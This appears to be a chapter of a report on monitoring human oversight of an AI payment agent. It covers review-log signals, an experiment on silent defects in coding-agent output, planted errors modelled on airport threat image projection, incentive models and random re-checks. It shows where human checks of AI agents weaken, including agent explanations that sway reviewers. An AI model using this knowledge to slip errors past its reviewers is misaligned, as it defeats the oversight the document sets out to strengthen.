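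In code review, the number of written comments is a similar signal. Yu and colleagues found that comments fell by an average of 0.48 per review among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points, while reviewers with stable approval rates commented about as much as before. But better code would also raise approval rates and reduce comments, so the two measures are not independent evidence of weaker checking.

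The results also depend on which reviews a researcher includes. The rise in approvals was clear for GitHub's own agent, Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for each of the other three agents included zero. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same GitHub dataset have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on the agents, projects and thresholds used. An invoice company could have the same problem if it pools utility bills with payments to new suppliers, so it should look for changes within each type of payment before drawing conclusions from the total.

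### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well such signals match actual detection. Their 36 participants, all with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python, used a coding agent to complete six short tasks in two rounds of three. Each round contained three conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

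- The agent's code was correct and passed the automated tests.
- The code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the tests.
- The code had a visible defect, which failed the tests and came with a comment explaining the problem.

Participants had to pass the tests before finishing a task, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. One task was to total customers' charges and refunds, and the silent defect left out the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

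The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which participants rated from 1 to 5 after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The invoice company's log could record the first two, but only the third corresponds to its catch rate.

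Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. So when a reviewer says a payment is definitely correct, that is very weak evidence that it is.

Visible activity was also a poor guide to how well participants checked the code. Participants made at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. Some reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, the participant produced the right evidence but misread it.

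| What participants did on silent-defect tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made an additional check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

The difference between the rounds may be the most important result for anyone who monitors reviewers. The share of defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%, while the number of tasks with an additional check hardly changed. A log that recorded only whether people had done extra checking would not have shown this near doubling, and presumably might not show a halving either. The participants may have improved because they learned from practice, or because they saw their results after the first round. One said those results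 had made him suspect a trap.

### Time, gaze and self-ratings in the experiment

Time on task was a better signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This gap probably exaggerates how well time predicts detection, because participants who found the defect also had to fix it and retest the code.

Review time was also misleading when comparing different tasks. On the task with charges and refunds, participants averaged 6.1 minutes and resolved 75% of the silent defects. On the task with overlapping class times, they averaged 8.7 minutes and resolved 8%. A company that inspected only its fastest reviews might therefore examine the wrong kind of payment. It should compare each review with others of the same kind of payment.

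Participants who resolved a defect spent about 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who resolved it may have been reading or thinking during that time. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the two groups. Software that treats activity as a sign of attention could penalise people for stopping to think.

The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Eye movements differed between successful and unsuccessful tasks, but most of the differences disappeared, and one reversed, when the researchers compared each participant's successes with their own failures. The watch measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An invoice company would gain little from such equipment, and its reviewers would have good reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even ordinary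 behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

Self-rated thoroughness was a better signal than confidence, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were not more thorough than others, so a company couldn't use the ratings to rank its reviewers. It could, however, ask each reviewer to rate their checking on a few payments a week and look for a drop in that person's ratings. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, in which case the ratings would be less useful when nobody finds anything.

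### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after the task with the visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but that the effect may fade after a single success.

If this is right, the extra alertness would rarely help reviewers catch a reliable agent's errors. With an error rate of 1%, the invoice reviewer sees an average of 99 correct payments between errors, so the alertness would have worn off before almost every error.

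The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the mix of tasks differed between the two groups. The difference did remain statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. The 9% is also suspiciously low. Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, and if the effect of a warning merely wears off, detection should return to roughly that level. Chance or the choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap.

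The whole experiment has similar limits. It used short exercises with artificial defects, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. Detection varied so much between tasks that six different tasks would probably have produced an overall rate quite different from 39%. The study lasted one session, so it can't show how these signals change as someone reviews the same agent for a year. The finding that reviewers can be confident and active but still detect defects poorly is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the exact catch rate or on comparing small groups.

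### When to look more closely

A sudden increase in rejections in the log is a good reason to investigate, starting with the agent. A fall in rejections is more worrying for oversight if the automated grader still flags as many payments as before, because the agent probably hasn't improved. The company should also investigate if a reviewer approves payments too quickly to have done the required checks, stops opening the evidence for high-risk payments, or spends no more time on complicated payments than on simple ones.

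Each of these comparisons should involve the same reviewer, type of payment and version of the screen. Several signals that change together are stronger evidence than one, but a clearer screen could reduce review time, clicks and questions all at once. The company should therefore examine some of the approved payments before it decides that anyone has become careless, even when its confidence is high.

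A normal-looking review log doesn't prove that oversight is good. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a person's approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. As evidence that approval works, it lists approval time, edit rate and rejection rate, along with samples of review quality and tests with incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends tracking approvals per hour and review time together with the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

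Both recommendations add a measurement that is missing from the log, because even honest and diligent reviewers may be checking for the wrong risk. A reviewer who opened every supplier's file and spent 40 seconds on each payment, but compared only the names, would have an exemplary log and would still have approved payment 48213. Reviewers who know which figures their manager watches can also learn to produce them.

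## Planting known errors to measure the catch rate

The review log doesn't show how many of the approved payments were wrong. To measure how well review catches errors, the invoice company can plant some by adding payments it knows are wrong to the agent's proposals in the queue. Because the company knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate a catch rate directly, as experimenters do in a laboratory.

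### Choosing and building the errors

The company first lists the errors it wants to measure, such as duplicate invoices, wrong amounts and changed bank details. The list should include rare but expensive errors, with both easy and hard versions of each type. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how workers check AI output, early checking finds obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as recalculating a figure or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. If every planted error is obvious, the catch rate covers only the easy part of the reviewer's work.

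The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose the company plants 40 duplicates and 40 changed bank details, and the reviewer catches 26 of the duplicates (65%) and 6 of the changed details (15%). The overall rate is 32 of 80, or 40%. But if four in five of the agent's real errors were changed bank details and the rest were duplicates, the reviewer would catch only 25% of them. The company should therefore report each type separately, and weight the types by how often they occur in real work when it calculates a total.

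*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), a theoretical paper on paying people to check AI output, suggests either showing reviewers the AI's past mistakes or altering correct outputs. The paper says that past mistakes preserve the natural distribution of the AI's failures, but that seems only partly true, because a company's stock of past mistakes contains only the ones somebody noticed. A reviewer tested on these will probably look better than they are. Altered outputs can include errors that nobody has caught before, but the alteration can leave clues, such as a payment summary that still mentions the original amount.

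It can be difficult to make planted errors hard enough. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools. His first set was too easy to tell the tools apart, so he made the errors harder, partly by deleting information from the papers. In the final set, the best tool caught 71 errors, and the seven that no tool caught were all deletions. People may also find a missing fact harder to notice than a wrong one. To plant such an error, the invoice company could delete the line in a delivery record that says half the goods never arrived.

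### Inserting, blocking and revealing them

If the company planted exactly 20 errors every week, a reviewer who had already found most of them might relax on Friday. Software can instead give each real payment a 1% chance of being followed by a planted one. That averages 20 a week, and the reviewer can't predict when the next one will come.

A planted payment should have a plausible date, invoice number and agent trace. To check that planted errors look real, the company can mix 20 of them with 20 real errors and ask a colleague which are which. If the colleague is right much more than half the time, reviewers will probably learn to tell them apart too.

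The payment system needs a hidden list of planted payments and must refuse to execute any of them, even after the reviewer has approved them. The company should test this block before planting anything in the live queue. When the planted error is a change of bank details, the company can also use an account it owns as the false destination, which limits the damage if the block fails. It must keep planted payments out of its accounting records, messages to suppliers, and any data it uses to train the agent or calculate the agent's error rate.

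The record for each planted error should include its type and difficulty, along with the usual fields. The reviewer's reason matters, since someone who rejects a payment because of its due date has not caught the false account number planted in it.

The company should then show the reviewer what they missed and the evidence for it. A visible failure can restore attention, at least for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The company should then retire the item for the whole team, since reviewers talk to each other. It can build a new example of the same error type.

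### Planted bombs in airport X-ray images

Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. According to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a web page from the supplier QinetiQ, UK regulation provides for the technique in cabin baggage screening, and QinetiQ has supported it for over 20 years.

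Threat image projection systems typically add a threat to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it. The European Union requires additional training for screeners who detect too few planted items.

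Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. To find out whether detection of planted images predicted detection of real threats, they compared the screeners' results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item.

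However, screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. The covert tests may have been unusually hard, but Buser and colleagues take the gap as a sign that planted images are on average easier to detect than real threats. An invoice company should likewise expect planted errors to be easier to catch than real ones, and use them more to detect changes in the catch rate than to measure its exact level.

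Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted images it takes to measure differences between screeners reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, and reaching it took about 100 planted images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for an individual, which took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year.

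The numbers rose because screeners' detection rates had climbed above 90%, leaving little room for differences. A company whose reviewers catch almost every planted error should likewise replace the easy ones. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, since the airport had committed only to replacing at least 10% of them a year. Familiarity can't easily explain all of the rise in detection rates, because the average screener saw about 1,650 planted images over the four years, drawn from two collections of roughly 1,000 each, although each object appeared in four views.

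Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), recommended pooling data over time and using a large, representative collection of threats. According to Buser and colleagues, its scores were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage. The checked-baggage system used complete images of bags, which staff could inspect in advance, while the cabin system added a threat to the image of whatever bag was being screened. This is a reason to prepare whole invoices rather than let software alter live ones automatically.

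Automatic insertion can also produce images that look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 such images with and without the planted threat. About one in six images contained an artefact, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Threats were easier to find when they were poorly aligned, but not when they seemed to pass through another object. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that without alignment artefacts, the share of threats missed at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

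Artefacts had only a small effect on the average. How often they occurred depended heavily on the surroundings, from about 7% of images of bags to about 45% of images of loose items. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using moderately complex bags. For an invoice company, this suggests planting a wrong quantity in an order with several lines, where it stands out less than on a one-line phone bill.

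Planted items can also show when checking weakens. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then declined faster as the shift went on. The invoice company could compare the catch rates for errors planted at the start and end of the day, although it would need to collect results for several months.

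Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may mislead screeners who encounter threats only as planted images. When the system tells them that a bag contains no planted image, they may assume the bag is safe. Similarly, an invoice reviewer who rejects a payment and immediately learns that it was not a test might conclude that nothing was wrong with it. The company should therefore investigate a rejected payment before telling the reviewer whether it was a test.

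### Gold questions and trials with AI

Companies that pay people to label data, for example by marking the objects in a photograph, use a similar method. They mix in "gold questions", whose answers they already know. According to Yin and colleagues, the companies use the results to screen workers, decide how much weight to give each worker's labels, and set bonuses or penalties.

Gold questions work less well when an AI suggests the answers. If the invoice company used randomly chosen past payments as gold questions, a reviewer who approved everything would score about 99%. A planted error is a gold question for which the AI's suggestion is wrong, so a reviewer can't pass by accepting it.

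Anthropic, Hutchison and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues used known errors in their experiments on people who review AI work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they reviewed a detailed list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. They found errors faster with a new display.

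None of these experiments followed people through months of their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The airport data come from screeners doing their real jobs, but an X-ray image is very different from an agent's proposal. There is good evidence that planted errors can measure checking at work, but much less on how well they measure people's checking of AI agents.

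In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically put errors into AI output, track which ones reviewers find, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. The article gives no results from a company that has tried this.

### What 80 planted errors can show

At 20 planted errors a week, the invoice company has 80 after four weeks. If the reviewer catches 32, the estimated catch rate is 40%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

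catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number planted)

or about 29% to 51%. A single week's 20 errors are too few to be of much use. Four weeks are enough to rule out the original 80% but not to distinguish 40% from 45%.

To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ between two periods, the company needs roughly this many planted errors in each:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

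where p̄ is the average of the two catch rates. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | about 23 | just over a week |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | 4 weeks |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 | nearly 15 weeks |

Planted errors therefore reveal a collapse in the catch rate quickly but a gradual decline slowly. The figures above are for the whole queue. If four people share the reviewing equally, each sees about five planted errors a week, so it takes 16 weeks to collect 80 for one person.

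### Recovering the agent's error rate

The catch rate also makes the rejection rate informative. In the example, the reviewer rejects 0.6% of real payments, and the company learns from following up the rejections that the false rejection rate is 0.2%. The formula for the rejection rate can then be solved for the one unknown:

error rate = (rejection rate − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

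This gives (0.6% − 0.2%) / (40% − 0.2%), or about 1%. The weekly counts give the same result. If the reviewer caught 8 real errors and catches 40% of all errors, the agent must have made about 20, of which 12 escaped. The company has to remove the planted payments from the counts before calculating, because the reviewer catches 8 of them in an average week, which would raise the number of rejections from 12 to 20.

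Over four weeks, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from roughly 0.6% to 1.6%, because both the catch rate and the number of real errors caught are uncertain. That is precise enough to tell a good agent from one whose error rate has returned to 5%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches real errors as often as planted ones. If the reviewer caught only 20% of real errors, the 8 caught would mean there were 40 in total, and the agent's error rate would be 2% instead of 1%. Planted errors that are too easy to catch therefore make both the reviewer and the agent look better than they are.

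### Poor discrimination or reluctance to reject

A low catch rate can mean that a reviewer can't tell wrong payments from right ones, or that they can but hesitate to reject. Planted errors supply the catch rate that signal detection theory needs to separate the two, and following up rejections supplies the false rejection rate. Suppose two reviewers each handle 2,000 payments a week and catch 40% of planted errors:

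| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments wrongly rejected per week | 1 (0.05%) | 40 (2%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 3.0 | about 1.8 |
| Catch rate if the false rejection rate were 1% | about 76% | about 30% |

Reviewer A tells wrong payments from correct ones nearly as well as the reviewer in the example did at first, but rejects a payment only when almost certain. Perhaps suppliers complain about delays, or each rejection requires a long form. The company could let A query a payment without delaying it. Reviewer B rejects many correct payments and still misses most errors, so B needs training, better evidence on the screen, or more time.

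This requires a usable false rejection rate, which Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate for the airport. Many rejections there weren't for suspected weapons, because screeners also stop bags for oversized liquids and electronics that passengers forgot to remove. The invoice company would have the same problem if its reviewer also rejected payments for missing cost codes, unless the log recorded the reason for each rejection.

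### Why paying for accuracy becomes so expensive

Yin and colleagues also use planted errors to solve an incentive problem that Bastani and Cachon identified. When an agent is almost always right, careful checking hardly changes the result, so paying a reviewer for good results gives them little reason to check.

In the model by Yin and colleagues, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort has a cost to the reviewer, c(e), and determines the share of errors they catch, q(e). If the agent's error rate is p, the share of payments that end up correct is

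1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the company pays an amount R for every payment that ends up correct. Extra effort then increases the reviewer's expected income by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the increase in the catch rate per unit of extra effort. The p appears because effort makes no difference when the agent was right anyway. A reviewer who wants to maximise income minus effort keeps trying harder until this gain equals the extra cost, c′(e). The company therefore has to pay

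R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

When the agent's error rate halves, R doubles.

Yin and colleagues prove two lower limits on expected pay, W, for any effort above a chosen minimum. The first applies to pay that rises in proportion to accuracy, for a reviewer who values every euro equally:

expected W ≥ C / p

The other covers every payment rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for better work, including bonuses for reaching a target:

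expected W ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort and can differ between the two results, and μ⁻¹ converts the reviewer's satisfaction with money back into money. For a reviewer who values every euro equally, reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the first limit by five but raises the second by only about half. Both limits grow without bound as p approaches zero. The results also apply to ordinary gold questions, because those too reward accuracy on work the AI usually gets right.

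This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The model doesn't allow negative pay, so the company can't fine a reviewer €80 for an escaped error after paying them a few cents for the check. Large fines would restore the incentive cheaply, but few people would accept such a job. The proof of the logarithmic limit also requires a single rule for paying reviewers to work at every error rate. A company that redesigned the rule as the agent improved, for example by paying a bonus only for ever longer runs without an escaped error, might get around the limit, but it would then have to re-check every payment in the run, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

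In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says a rational manager might instead delay the better AI, let it work without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The Initiative also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones.

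### Paying for planted errors instead

Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for catching planted errors, which they call sentinel tasks. Each task has a probability ρ of being a sentinel, and the reviewer receives a bonus b for each one they get right. The reviewer then chooses the effort at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

where μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus. The agent's error rate, p, no longer appears, so the incentive stays the same however good the agent becomes.

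The difference in cost can be enormous. Yin and colleagues illustrate their result with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If the units are euros, checking one invoice with full effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of €0.50. This table shows what the invoice company would have to pay to achieve a catch rate of 80% on 2,000 payments a week, either by rewarding every correct payment or by planting errors at a rate of 1%:

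| Agent's error rate | Reward per correct payment | Total rewards per week | Total sentinel bonuses per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €16 | about €32,000 | €1,280 |
| 1% | €80 | about €160,000 | €1,280 |
| 0.1% | €800 | about €1.6 million | €1,280 |

The sentinel bonus is €80 per planted error caught, the same as the reward in the middle row, because planted and real errors are equally common in that case. But the company pays the bonus about 16 times a week, while it pays the reward for nearly all 2,000 payments, most of which were correct before anyone checked them.

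No company would pay €160,000 a week for this, and ordinary reviewers check work without such rewards. The model assumes a rational reviewer who knows the agent's error rate and the share of planted errors, and who works only as hard as the money justifies. Real reviewers may also care about their reputation or doing the job properly. But money can't remove some causes of missed errors, such as fatigue or lost skill.

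Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data and found that it could reduce the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. The reviewers in these tests were simulated and behaved as the model predicted. In a further test, they put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still did better than the alternatives. None of these tests measured whether real people would respond at all.

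For an approval queue, the bonus also needs a safeguard that the model doesn't include. In data labelling, a worker earns the bonus by supplying the right label, but an invoice reviewer who only has to click "reject" could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The company would have to require the reviewer to identify the error, or deduct from the bonus for each false rejection.

A bonus also ties pay to individual scores, which are imprecise and may come to be resented by reviewers. Most companies should probably start by using planted errors only to measure checking, and consider bonuses if the catch rate stays low after improving the screen and the workload.

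### The costs and limits of planting

Unrealistic planted errors weaken both the measurement and the incentive. A reviewer who can always recognise them could carefully check the payments that contain them and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues show that partial recognition does less harm. As long as reviewers think an ordinary payment might contain a planted error, they have some reason to check it, though less than before. They also argue that a planted error can be easy to correct as long as finding it takes the same careful checking as finding a real one. A false account number meets that condition if the reviewer has to open the supplier's file to see it.

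Planting also makes errors more common in the reviewer's work. In the example, 20 planted errors double the share of wrong payments that the reviewer sees, from 1% to about 2%, and a planting rate of 4% would raise it to nearly 5%. Because people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, the planted errors may improve the reviewer's checking, which is one purpose of threat image projection. The measured catch rate remains valid while planting continues, since the reviewer checks real payments under the same conditions. But it may be too high for months without planting, so a company that plants errors only during an annual audit could overestimate its catch rate for the rest of the year.

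Most of the time goes into preparation. If the reviewer spends a minute on each planted payment, 20 a week take 20 minutes to review, but a colleague who needs 15 minutes to build and check each one spends five hours. A company could reduce this by altering payments with software and having a person inspect the results, or by planting fewer errors each week and taking longer to measure the catch rate. When agents work for hours on one task, such as writing a large program, each planted error takes much more of the reviewer's time, and a company may never collect 80.

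Reviewers may also see planted errors as a trap. The airport screeners knew that the system monitored their detection, and an invoice company should likewise announce the practice before it starts, without revealing which payments are planted, and explain who will see the results. Sharing team results anonymously, as Coney proposes, seems a better start than ranking people on 20 errors each. Staff may also dismiss a real fraud as "probably another test", so the company should require them to treat every suspicious payment as real until the system confirms otherwise.

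The most serious limitation is that a company can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Before payment 48213, perhaps nobody at the invoice company had considered that a regular supplier's invoice might have a new account number. Its reviewers could have caught every planted duplicate and wrong amount and still approved that payment. *Threat image projection system*, a US patent, mentions showing screeners new kinds of contraband as they are discovered. A company can likewise add each new type of error once it knows about it, but by then at least one such error has happened.

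A related problem is that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. Litvak considered a statistical remedy. If review catches only 10% of one type, each error it finds could be counted as ten. He points out that this fails for types that no reviewer catches, because zero times any number is still zero. To discover those errors, someone has to examine approved payments without knowing in advance what is wrong with them.

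## Re-checking a random sample of approved work

To find the errors that nobody thought to plant, the invoice company has to search the payments the reviewer approved. In the example, after a year, 12 of the 1,988 payments the reviewer approves each week are wrong. The company can look for them with re-checks, which are second, independent and more thorough reviews of payments the first reviewer has already decided on.

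### Drawing the sample

If the company re-checked only payments that looked suspicious, it would probably find more errors per hour, but it couldn't tell how common errors are. According to MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, uses recovery audit contractors to carry out targeted audits and get money back, while a separate testing programme measures the rate of improper payments. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, draws a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims a year for the testing programme. HHS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts the improper payment rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 6.55%, or $28.83 billion.

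Not all of that money went to the wrong place. HealthExec's *CMS releases ‘improper payment’ data, showing a small rise for Medicare Advantage* reports that the figure includes underpayments and payments with too little information to judge. The invoice company should report "cannot tell" as a separate result so that a missing delivery note isn't mistaken for an agent error.

Software should draw the sample after the reviewer has decided, so that nobody knows in advance which approvals will be re-checked. Someone also has to make sure the re-checks happen. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports a radiology pilot in which doctors completed only 76% of the 2,241 reviews assigned to them, with individual completion rates ranging from 26% to 100%. If busy people skip slow items, such as long invoices, the remaining sample is no longer random.

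### Hiding the first decision

The best evidence on hiding the first decision from the second reviewer comes from breast screening in England, where two people read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared readings of about 1.1 million women's mammograms. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first decision was hidden and in 33.0% if it was visible. The gap suggests that some second readers went along with the first reader's decision when they could see it, though the study was observational and the screening centres may have differed in other ways.

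When the first reader had *not* recalled the woman, hiding that decision from the second reader made almost no difference. At a woman's first screening, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of these cases either way. This is the closer parallel to re-checking approved payments. Nearly all mammograms and invoices pass, so the second person already expects a pass and learns little from seeing that the first person gave one.

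Hiding the agent's explanation may therefore matter more than hiding the approval. In Anthropic's trial, most of the professional analysts chose whichever method the agent argued for. The second reviewer should start from the invoice, the order and the supplier's file, and see the agent's "account verified" statement only after recording a judgement.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit of 400 test items drawn at random from 6,913. Three reviewers judged each item without seeing the reference answer, the verdicts of language models or each other's answers. They learned what change the item was meant to contain only after making a first judgement. They then settled their disagreements by checking the text and wrote down their reasons.

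Hiding the approval is pointless if the second reviewer knows that every payment in the sample was approved. The company can mix in the week's 12 rejected payments, which also helps it measure the false rejection rate. Medicare's sample also includes denied claims, according to CMS's *Introduction Comprehensive Error Rate Testing CERT Program*.

### Settling disagreements

A second reviewer with the same 12 seconds and the same screen as R3 would probably have approved payment 48213 too. So the re-check has to include steps the first review lacks, such as opening the supplier's file every time and calling the supplier on the number already on file about any new bank account. If this takes ten minutes per payment, 200 re-checks take about 33 hours, or most of one person's week.

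Careful experts disagree too often to treat every disagreement as an error. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies and reports discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. In one of these studies, of 143 scans of cancer patients, the second reading differed in a major way in 17% of cases but changed the treatment in only 3%.

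When errors are rare, the second reviewer's false alarms can outnumber the real errors they find. If 0.6% of approved payments are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains 1.2 errors on average. If the second reviewer wrongly flags 1% of correct payments, they will also raise about two false alarms in that sample.

When two radiologists disagree about an image, a third reader is sometimes asked to decide. The third reader knows what the disagreement is about in arbitration, but judges the image without knowing there is one in "pseudo-arbitration". Geijer and Geijer cite a 1978 study of 100 chest X-rays in which pseudo-arbitration was the most effective way of combining readings and cut errors by 37%. Disagreements about invoices seldom need a deciding vote, because a phone call or a delivery record can usually settle them. A third opinion is more useful for judgement calls, such as whether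 a partial delivery justifies partial payment.

The second reviewer can also miss errors, and these go uncounted because nobody investigates a payment that both reviewers approve. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that an audit always reveals an error. If the second reviewer finds only 80% of escaped errors, the company will count fewer than 10 of the 12. Planting a few known errors among the re-checks would give a rough estimate of how many the second reviewer misses. The calculations below ignore these misses and assume that the company settles every disagreement correctly.

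### What 200 re-checks can show

A random re-check of 200 approved payments finds none of the 12 errors nearly 30% of the time. The chance that any one payment is correct is about 99.4%, and 0.994 multiplied by itself 200 times is about 0.30. (The exact figure for a single week's payments is 28%, because the company never draws the same payment twice.)

A clean result is therefore compatible with a fair number of errors. The rule of three gives the limit. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly

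upper bound = 3 / n

The 3 comes from finding the error rate at which a sample of n re-checks has a 5% chance of being clean. That rate solves (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when the rate is small it is about 3/n. For 200 clean re-checks the upper bound is 1.5%, or about 30 escaped errors a week. The company would need about 500 clean re-checks to rule out more than 12 a week.

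Finding one error in a sample of 200 leaves a wide range of plausible error rates. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.8%, or 55 escaped errors a week.

Finding a failure takes far fewer audits when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people understand the research that AI systems produce, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited work fails. At the invoice company's 0.6% failure rate, the same chance requires about 760 audits.

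| Aim | Random re-checks needed | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one escaped error | about 500 | 2–3 weeks |
| Escape rate to within 0.3 percentage points | about 2,600 | 13 weeks |
| 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.6% to 1.2% | about 3,900 in each period | over 19 weeks in each period |

A large deterioration is easier to detect. After the bad update in the example, 60 errors escape each week, and re-checking 200 approved items finds about six of them on average. The chance of finding none is below 1%. So 200 re-checks a week are a reasonable guard against a collapse, and over several months they give a fair estimate of how many errors escape, but you can learn very little from one week in which they find no errors.

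The company should also fix the sample size in advance. A manager who recalculates a 95% interval after every payment and stops when it looks reassuring will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated recalculating the interval after each of 3,000 tasks. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of runs, but were wider.

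### Checking risky payments more often

The company can find more errors in the same number of hours by dividing the approved payments into groups, or strata, and sampling the risky ones more heavily. Suppose 188 of the 1,988 approved payments are to new suppliers or exceed €10,000, and these contain 9 of the 12 escaped errors. If the company re-checks 100 payments from this group and 100 of the other 1,800, it finds about five errors on average, compared with 1.2 if it draws 200 at random from all approved payments.

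It then has to undo the imbalance in the arithmetic. Each high-risk payment in the sample stands for 1.88 payments, and each ordinary one stands for 18:

estimated escapes = 1.88 × errors found among high-risk payments + 18 × errors found among the rest

Without these weights, the company would take five errors in 200 as 2.5% and conclude that about 49 errors escape each week.

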